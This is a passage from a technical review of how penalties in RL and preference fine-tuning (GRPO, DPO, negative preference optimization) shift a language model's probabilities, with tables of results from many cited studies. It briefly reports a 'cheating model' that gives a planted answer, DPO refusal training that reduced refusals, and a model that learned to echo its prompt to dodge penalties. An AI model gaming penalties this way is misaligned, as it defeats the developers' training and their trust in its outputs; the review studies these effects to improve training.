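The normalised entropy lies between 0 and 1, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. Because the sum only grows, late tokens get the weakest penalty. If the normalised entropy averaged 0.05, the hundredth token would receive about 8% of the full weight. This weighting would suit the cheating model poorly, because that model reasons first and gives the planted answer at the end.

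The results don't settle which direction is better. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model finished at 84.6% with both this method and ordinary GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 68.6% with this method and 66.0% with ordinary GRPO, a difference within the margin of error of about four points. Chawla and colleagues put more weight on stability, because the variance of the training reward was 3.6 times lower with this method on the larger model. But it was almost twice as high on the smaller one. They also list the same variance for ordinary GRPO at both model sizes, 0.0885. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that, so I would not rely on either comparison.

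In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the surprisal of each sampled token, −log p, rather than a property of the whole distribution. Surprisal is high for low-probability tokens. To keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform, one variant weakens penalties on the highest-surprisal tokens in bad responses and strengthens rewards on those in good responses, but only while the model's average entropy is below a target. They report average accuracy 4% to 8% above DAPO and other baselines on AIME 2024 and 2025, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

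All three methods use the model's uncertainty at a token to estimate how responsible that token is for the outcome. This estimate may fail for a well-learned fault. If the cheating model is 99% sure of "E" by the time it writes the answer, HAPO weakens the penalty on that token because it treats the token as routine. The method would then work only if the model was still undecided at some earlier token. None of the three papers measures whether training removed an unwanted behaviour.

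### How many weights change

Early research on which weights change during training seemed to favour the path picture. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They then repeated two of the training runs, one with DPO and one with on-policy reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the original runs and did at least as well on average in the tests.

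The same study found that the changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices. The change to each matrix was also almost full rank, so it did not reduce to a few directions. These findings are good reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning targets the part of the network responsible for a behaviour.

The penalty also doesn't seem to be what makes the changes sparse. SFT on a model's own correct answers, with no penalty, left about 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which has a negative gradient, left only about 7% unchanged when the training text was unlike the model's own output. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) conclude that the most important factor is how closely the training text resembles the model's own output.

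Later work found that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. The trainer usually stores a more precise copy of the weights in which these small changes add up, so many of them are hidden only for a time. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so at a typical learning rate of 0.000003 the weight needs around 26 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes. A weight of 0.0005 can change in a single step. Whether a weight visibly changes therefore depends partly on its initial size. Miahi and Belilovsky use this to explain why 99% of the weights receive a gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same BF16 value.

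Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the rounding explanation in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. If the same behaviour can come with sparse or dense changes, the sparsity can't be what produces it.

The count of unchanged weights also depends on how researchers measure it. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a public mathematics model, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO left 53.8% of the weights unchanged, using a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for the same model, using a fixed tolerance of 0.00001.

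The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, makes an even larger difference. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared two optimisers for training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. AdamW, the usual choice, changed about 9% of the weights, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.5% and 70.0% respectively with the longer response limit. They suspect that AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. The 0.01% is still some 800,000 weights, and these too were spread across the layers.

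Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because the weights that change are not randomly distributed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and reinforcement learning algorithms. When they compared pairs of these models, an average of 58% of the weights in one attention matrix that had changed in at least one of the two had changed in both, against 43% expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates towards certain regions whatever the task. If so, the positions of the changed weights depend more on the starting model than on the behaviour that training targeted.

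Training for the same skill does not produce the same change, either. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that started from the same weights and learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. In almost every layer the two updates were nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions had almost nothing in common. This is compatible with the overlap in positions, because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. Wu and colleagues infer that each run strengthened a different circuit for the same task. That may be true, but the measurement doesn't establish it, because noise could also make two updates with millions of entries nearly orthogonal.

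None of these studies was designed to penalise a specific fault, and a list of changed weights would not locate the path that produces one. That requires an intervention, such as restoring the old weights in one part of the model and checking whether the fault returns while other behaviour stays the same.

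## Where the lost probability goes

Because probabilities add up to one, whatever a penalised output loses goes to other outputs. The gains are very uneven. If the penalised output was already unlikely, most other outputs can lose probability too, while the most likely one gains.

### A penalty on an unlikely word

Suppose a model is choosing the next word after "The sky is". It gives "blue" a probability of 50%, "clear" 30%, "grey" 15% and "green" 5%. With a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of −1, the logit update has these results:

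| | "blue" | "clear" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Penalty on "blue" | 32.4% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Penalty on "clear" | 68.7% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Penalty on "green" | 57.9% | 28.5% | 12.2% | 1.4% |

Penalising "blue" raises the probability of all three alternatives, but penalising "clear" or "green" raises only the probability of "blue". In the last row, "green" loses 3.6 points and "blue" gains 7.9. The other 4.3 points come from "clear" and "grey", although neither was penalised.

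This happens because a penalty raises every other logit in proportion to that word's own probability. When "green" is penalised, the logit of "blue" rises by 0.5 and that of "grey" by only 0.15, so "grey" falls behind. For a very small step, an unpenalised word v gains only if

pᵥ > Σᵢ pᵢ² − pₛ

where pₛ is the probability of the penalised word. The sum of squares is the average probability of a word drawn from the model, which is 36.5% here. A penalty on "green" sets the bar at 31.5%, and only "blue" clears it. A penalty on "blue" puts the bar below zero, so everything else gains. For "clear" the bar is 6.5%, which means that "grey" would gain at first if the steps were small. Its slight loss in the table comes from the unrealistically large learning rate.

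The threshold for gaining probability rises as the model gets more confident. If one word has a probability of 90%, the sum of the squared probabilities is at least 81%, and a penalty on any other word lowers the probability of every word except the 90% one.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. Ren's 2025 thesis describes it in a simplified model where only the output layer learns. In that model, the penalised output always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other outputs always becomes more likely. The remaining outputs tend to lose more probability when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised output was less likely to begin with.

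Nothing in this process favours good outputs, so penalising a rare fault can strengthen a common one. In the earlier example, the cheating model gave the planted answer "E" a probability of 67%, the correct answer "D" 24% and "A", which is also wrong, 9%. If the trainer penalises "A", "E" rises to 79% and "D" falls to 19%.

### Why on-policy training is gentler

Suppose the trainer keeps penalising "green". After five steps, "blue" has 92.5% of the probability, "clear" 6.0%, "grey" 1.5% and "green" about 0.002%. Most of the loss to acceptable words came late, as "clear" still had 28.5% when "green" was already down to 1.4%.

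This can happen with off-policy methods such as gradient ascent and ordinary DPO. An on-policy penalty applies only when the model produces "green", which is 5% of the time at first, so the average push is multiplied by 0.05. One average step takes "blue" from 50% to 50.5% and "green" from 5% to 4.7%. Once "green" is at 0.1%, the average push is a thousandth of the off-policy one.

However, on-policy and off-policy penalties on "green" push in the same direction, so with small enough steps they would take the model through the same sequence of probabilities at different speeds. On-policy training protects "clear" and "grey" because it almost stops once "green" is rare, which also leaves "green" with some probability. A developer can't remove the remaining probability of "green" without losing that protection, unless something else in the training supports the acceptable words.

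GRPO's normalisation slightly weakens this protection. One bad response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, about three times what it would get without the division by the standard deviation. The push against bad responses still shrinks as they become rarer.

Ren uses the squeezing effect to explain why on-policy versions of DPO have often outperformed off-policy ones in experiments. This is plausible, but on-policy data also differ in other ways, such as how closely they match the model's current mistakes.

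### Why a preferred answer doesn't cancel the squeeze

DPO can still cause squeezing, even though it raises one response while lowering another. The two updates cancel for other words only while the responses share the same preceding text. If the preferred response starts "I think" and the rejected one starts "I don't believe", the shared text ends after "I", and the squeeze from the rejected response accumulates from then on.

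Ren tested this with a very small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. The preferred and rejected sequences were random, equally long and equally weighted. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, whereas training on both made them more peaked. Ren's explanation is that positive updates raise the probability of many different outputs, while negative updates all add probability to the outputs that are already most likely, whichever output they penalise.

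Something similar happens in language models. In the original paper, Ren and Sutherland set out to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. In one experiment Ren describes, a model went through ten epochs (passes over the data) of SFT and then DPO. Once DPO began, the log-probabilities of most of the tracked responses, including responses unlike anything in the training data, fell much faster than under continued SFT. To find where the probability went, Ren tracked an artificial sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position, and its probability rose throughout. The sequence need not be grammatical, and Ren connects its rise to the repetitive text that models sometimes produce after long DPO training.

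The proposed remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer improbable when DPO applies its negative gradient. Before DPO, this extra training made the model slightly worse. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of the usual pipeline 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. The drawback is that the method first teaches the model the responses it is meant to avoid. Ren considers this generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the preferred one, but not when it is harmful.

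### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the fall in the probability of preferred responses, which they call likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with in a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, in separate runs for ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged across these runs.

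| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Bad tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | none noted |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The cause must lie in the weights and hidden representations that the tokens share, because the logit update alone should always raise the preferred token's probability when each response is a single token.

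Razin and colleagues analyse this by treating the final hidden representation as directly trainable. Each token has its own vector of output weights, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the representation. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights. This also raises the logit of any other token whose weights point in that direction.

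An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), because "No" is milder and more ordinary. Adding (1, 1) to the model's representation changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires. But if "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 85%, 5% and 10%, "Yes" now has 86% and "No" has 13%. This happens because the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share cancels out in the subtraction, so training pushes the model towards agreement and ordinary words, which favours "Yes".

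In a real model the update also changes the output weights, and that change favours "No". Which part of the update has the larger effect depends on the model, and this may be why the falls in the table vary so much.

For longer responses, the overlap between hidden representations matters as well. Razin and colleagues add up the representations over all the tokens of each response, and call the totals S⁺ for the preferred response and S⁻ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

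CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A preference pair has a high score when the rejected response activates much the same units as the preferred one, so making the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The probability of the preferred responses fell more when scores were higher, and rose when scores were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

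### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same study shows that this can affect safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

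On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so these drops weren't a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training therefore mostly penalised one refusal while favouring another with a very similar representation, much as with "No" and "Never". Penalising refusals doesn't fully explain why they became rarer, because training only on pairs in which both responses complied with the request had the same effect.

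The models generated the responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement. But the pairs stayed fixed while the models changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuous sampling would have prevented it.

Two changes prevented the fall in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the rates above where they had started, and adding an SFT term on the preferred responses raised them less. The filter has to discard most of the data. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again with more.

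### Correct steps in wrong answers

GRPO samples new responses throughout training, so it should suffer less. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the problem in GRPO. They call it lazy likelihood displacement. Correct responses gain very little probability, or lose some, even though training rewards them.

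Deng and colleagues measured how a single GRPO step changed the probability of correct answers. A model wrote eight answers to a mathematics question, took one step on them, and was then reset for the next question. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely after the step. When the researchers repeated the step with every negative advantage set to zero, the correct answers to many of the affected questions gained several times as much, which showed that the penalties on wrong answers had been suppressing them.

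The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30, and the correct answer is nine. A wrong response lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. The penalty also falls on the correct list of primes and on words such as "odd" and "intersection". The correct response words these steps differently, so the updates don't cancel as they did for the shared opening sentence. The penalty therefore affects the correct response too, through the shared weights.

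Deng and colleagues propose reducing the penalty on those tokens only. For each token in a wrong response, they estimate how much penalising it would lower the likelihood of the correct responses in the same group. They compare the token with each token in the correct responses, multiply the similarity of their hidden representations by the similarity of their prediction errors, and add up the results. If the total passes a threshold, they multiply the token's advantage by a factor below one. In the single-step tests the factor was zero, which removed the penalty, and the likelihood of the correct answers rose more than under ordinary GRPO on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

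They then trained four models on mathematics problems in full and averaged their accuracy over five tests:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent in direction, but they are small and rest on few questions. The largest, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on AMC, a competition test where each question is worth 2.5 points, which raised its score from 35.0% to 47.5%. The same model scored slightly lower on two of the larger tests. The single-step measurements support the mechanism more strongly than the accuracy figures support the remedy.

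Dropping the penalties altogether was not an improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 39.8% when only its correct answers counted, against 41.1% with ordinary GRPO.

### What the remedies do to the gradient

Squeezing is worst when a strong negative gradient meets an unlikely output, so several remedies weaken the gradient as the output gets rarer. Negative preference optimization, which Ren describes as DPO without its preferred half, does this for unlearning. Removing the preferred response from the DPO coefficient leaves

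σ(β × log(p / p_ref))

where p is the probability of the unwanted text and p_ref its probability under the reference model. The loss has a lower limit, unlike that of gradient ascent, and the push fades as p falls below p_ref.

Gating looks at the probability itself instead of comparing it with a reference. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by

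g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is almost fully open when s is well above 10% and nearly closed when it is well below. A second version uses the response's least likely tokens and a threshold of 0.5%.

When a bad answer is a single token, the downward push on its logit can be calculated directly. The table assumes the answer started at 50% probability and scales the coefficients to start at the same strength. The gate's row leaves out the factor that DPO applies to both responses.

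| Probability of the bad answer now | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Negative preference optimization, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Negative preference optimization, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Gate at 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| On-policy penalty, averaged over samples | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With a β of 0.1, negative preference optimization hardly protects the other outputs on an answer this short. It works better on long texts, whose total log-probability can fall much further. It also measures only the fall since training began, so text that was already rare under the reference model is penalized at full strength at the first step. Squeezing does the most damage when the penalized text is already rare. Because the method has no preferred response, the softmax determines which outputs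 replace the penalized one.

Mouiche and Bahi measured what the gate does to real responses. They trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's public preference data and recorded how far the log-probabilities moved from their values after SFT:

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
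| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate at 10% | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO produced by far the widest gap of the five, but it also lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely. A developer who monitored only the gap would have judged it the most successful. Ren's remedy of running SFT on both responses did not stop the preferred ones from becoming less likely here, although it somewhat reduced the fall for unrelated ones. This doesn't contradict the win rates in the thesis, because a judge compares the answers a model writes, and those can improve while the probability of a stored answer falls.

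The gate is less distinctive when compared with methods other than DPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO, which ties the scores of the responses to fixed targets, protected the preferred responses almost as well as the gate did. The problem also varies between models. Under ordinary DPO on the same data, LLaMA-7B's preferred responses fell by only 0.06, while those of Qwen1.5-7B fell by 6.2. Judge models preferred the gated models' responses in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts, so the lower figures could easily be due to chance.

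Gating weakens suppression. The rejected responses lost 7.3 in log-probability with the gate and 26.4 without it. Either fall makes an exact repeat of a long response very unlikely. But for a one-letter answer like the planted "E", a gate at 10% would remove nearly all the direct pressure while the model still gave that answer a few per cent of the time. The gate also depends only on how likely the rejected response is, so it doesn't prevent harm that has another cause. A pair like "No" and "Never" can do harm because their representations are similar, even while "Never" is still likely enough to keep the gate open.

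Selective token penalties address that similarity and leave the penalty at full strength elsewhere. This could work well for the cheating model. The reasoning that good and bad responses share would not be penalised, while at the final letter the prediction errors for "D" and "E" point in opposite directions, which favours keeping the penalty on "E". But the method needs correct responses in the group for comparison, so it can't help on prompts where the model always misbehaves. Deng and colleagues tested it on mathematical accuracy, not on an unwanted habit.

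A cruder way to favour good responses is to shift the rewards. Ren's example uses 0.9 and −0.1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, which makes the positive updates nine times as strong as the negative ones. GRPO's baseline would cancel this shift.

Other work attributes the problem more to the training process than to the penalty. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies DPO on models that process images and text, attributes it to rejected responses that the model can already tell apart easily. Their loss is small, but their gradient can stay large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to negative updates that make errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that discourages such curvature. Neither paper's method determines which output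 should replace the rejected one.

Weakening the negative gradient may also hurt generalisation, which these measurements don't capture. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO and found that the negative half had no clear role in steering the model on data like the training set, but helped steer it on other data later in training. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT. If so, a remedy that switches off the negative gradient early could preserve more of the acceptable outputs on the training prompts but suppress the unwanted behaviour less well on new ones.

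## Experiments that isolate the penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good responses and penalises bad ones in the same update, so its results don't show how much the penalties contribute. Zhu and colleagues separated the two by training one copy of a model only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only on its right answers, each with a reward of +1.

### Training on wrong answers alone

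The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. It generated eight responses to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a program checked the final answers. Neither copy was trained with a KL term, so neither was penalised for diverging from the original model.

Zhu and colleagues then drew 256 responses to each test problem and calculated Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If n responses include c right ones, the estimate for that problem is

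Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts scores 0.4% on it at Pass@1 and 100% at Pass@256. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can still solve at all.

| Training signal | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
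|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties and one-tenth rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts, and the model could still solve as many problems as before. With rewards alone, the share of problems the model never solved in 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME figures show the same pattern but are much weaker evidence, because the test has 30 problems and the highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by only four problems.

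Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, switching off its "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering. Penalties alone raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it scores with thinking mode on. Rewards alone didn't improve the score. The model evidently had this ability already, and the penalties brought it out.

### Why the right answers survived

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the logit update. When a penalty lowers the probability of a wrong token, most of that probability goes to tokens the model already favoured, which they call prior-guided redistribution. A reward lowers the probability of every token the model did not sample, including those that begin other right answers. Penalties also stop once the errors stop, whereas rewards keep reinforcing answers that are already right. In line with this explanation, entropy stayed close to its original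 level under penalties and fell quickly under rewards. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge and do not teach it new behaviour.

The contrast between the two runs is still odd. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer sum to one, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer is the same objective as raising the probability of a right one. Both runs should push the model in the same direction when averaged over enough fresh samples, apart from details such as how the loss weights long responses.

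The difference probably comes from chance in sampling. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. Penalty-only training doesn't change these probabilities, because neither solution is wrong. Reward-only training reinforces whichever solution the model samples. With a learning rate of 1, one sample of A raises its probability to 73%, which makes A more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. The first sample is equally likely to be B, so the average update is zero, but over many samples one solution tends to become dominant. If this is right, penalties preserve variety mainly because they stop changing the model once its answers are correct.

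The last row of the table shows the variant that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which keeps the penalty at −1 and cuts the reward for right answers to 0.1. On MATH, it matched the best Pass@1 and lost almost nothing at Pass@256. In standard GRPO, the smaller reward would make no difference because the normalisation cancels it.

### Rare right answers under ordinary GRPO

If chance in sampling narrows a model's range, ordinary GRPO should lose right answers too, especially those it rarely samples. Plyusov and colleagues tested this with rewards and penalties together. Let μ be the probability of a right answer of any kind and τ the probability of one rare kind. The chance that a group of N responses produces an update but contains no example of the rare kind is

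(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

With μ at 50% and τ at 5%, this chance is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight, a common choice, and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is lower for small groups because they often contain only right or only wrong answers and so produce no update, and lower for large groups because they usually include the rare kind.

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Its average Pass@256 on six mathematics tests was 70.5 before training. It rose to 75.0 with groups of two, fell to 64.1 with groups of eight, and was 70.1 with groups of 32. Pass@1 rose from 10.9 to between 36 and 40 in every case, so a developer who checked only single attempts would not have noticed the loss with groups of eight. Training with groups of eight also lowered average Pass@256 from 70.7 to 55.9 on three tests outside the training subject, which covered science questions, instruction-following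 and logic puzzles.

Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of right answers)^γ

with γ usually at 0.5. This weakens updates on problems that the model already solves most of the time. With groups of eight, it raised Pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 on mathematics and from 55.9 to 63.3 on the other three tests. Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, also improved on mathematics, from 59.9 to 63.4, so the problem is not peculiar to Qwen.

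These results support the claim that ordinary training can make a model lose rare good answers, but they do not show that the rewards alone cause the loss, because F-GRPO weakens penalties and rewards equally. The weaker penalties would be a drawback for a developer trying to remove an occasional fault. If one response in eight is bad, F-GRPO weakens its negative advantage from −2.65 to −0.94.

### Other models and harder tasks

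In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a direct replication outside the Qwen family. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic's synthetic logic puzzles. To isolate the penalties, they ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but excluded correct answers from the update. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training signal | MATH500 | SynLogic |
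|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 40.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, penalties only | 68.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, rewards only | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, both | 71.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama, before training | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, penalties only | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama, rewards only | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama, both | 38.6 | 21.0 |

Penalties alone produced most of the improvement on mathematics for both models, but no improvement on the puzzles for either. Based on the logit update, this may be because a model that is wrong 98% of the time has few right answers to gain the probability that a penalty frees, so most of it goes to other wrong answers. A reward directly raises the probability of the rare right answer. The normalisation may have added to the difference, since it gives a single right answer among eight an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one only −0.38.

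Wu and colleagues conclude that penalty-only training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by Pass@k. This explains the puzzle results well, but not Llama's mathematics results. They class Llama as poorly matched to mathematics, yet penalties alone raised its score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for full training. Prior skill is probably a matter of degree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) did not isolate penalties, but it also traces differences between Llama and Qwen to their pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

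Even within the Qwen family, the original result depends on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared penalties only, rewards only and both on three Qwen-derived models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either signal alone helped, but less than both together, except that penalties alone matched the combination at Pass@32. On a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, either signal alone made the model progressively worse during training.

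The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed differently under each signal. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. With penalties alone, its training reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and it eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produces irrelevant ones, which is roughly the opposite of squeezing.

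Tang and colleagues also varied the balance between rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They got the best results on held-out problems when positive advantages had half the weight of negative ones. Zhu and colleagues chose a tenth, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable because Tang and colleagues scaled advantages that DAPO had already normalised. Both studies still support weighting penalties more heavily than rewards while keeping some reward.

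### When training becomes unstable

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of penalty-only steps. They say that their variant that keeps rewards at one-tenth weight did not have this problem, and they suggest using penalties alone only as a warm-up. Their explanation had implied that penalties alone would preserve the model's knowledge, but they acknowledge that this protection may be too weak over long training.

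The variant may not be safe either. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same fixed values of −1 and 0.1 on the same model, and one run collapsed. The number of fully solved problems dropped sharply and wrong answers surged. They attribute the collapse to problems on which every response in the group is wrong. Standard GRPO skips such groups, but with fixed values all eight responses receive the full penalty, with no correct response to offset it. Other runs with these values stayed stable.

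Nan and colleagues still train on the all-wrong groups, but with a smaller penalty. Their method adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward when calculating the group's mean and spread. For eight wrong answers, this changes the advantage from 0 under GRPO to about −0.35, roughly a third of the fixed penalty. The method also clips negative updates more tightly than positive ones. On AIME 2025, it reached a Pass@256 of 60.0, against 53.3 for GRPO and 50.0 for the variant with one-tenth rewards. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, that variant had beaten GRPO by 56.7 to 50.0. A 30-problem test is too small to settle which of the two is better, though the variant kept its lead over GRPO at Pass@256 on the other two tests.

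The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that naive ways of using wrong answers often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, while artificial wrong answers with coherent reasoning did better. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) likewise found plausible but incorrect outputs much more effective in training. In tests by Deng and colleagues, however, penalising nearly right answers held back correct answers the most. The wrong answers that best teach a model to tell right from wrong may therefore be the riskiest to penalise as a whole. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by penalising only the tokens it identifies as flawed, and reports better results than its baselines on seven mathematics tests.

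### A model that retreated to safe text

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but many unwanted habits have no such check. Developers may then combine several penalties for different faults. Krishnan and Evans (2025) did this in *RLNVR* with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote social-media posts about news articles. Posts earned a reward of between 0.1 and 0.8 for resembling popular ones, and incurred separate penalties for copying the prompt, repeating phrases, resembling the other responses in the group and similar faults.

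The combined penalties exceeded the reward most posts could receive. The model began to repeat its prompt, then the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each task), and then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties rather than to write well. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and reworded the system prompt.

Group-based advantages make this plausible. Suppose six inventive posts each get a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.85, while two echoes each get a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.3. The totals are −0.45 for each inventive post and −0.2 for each echo, which give normalised advantages of −0.58 and 1.73. Training then makes echoing more likely, even though the echoes were penalised too.

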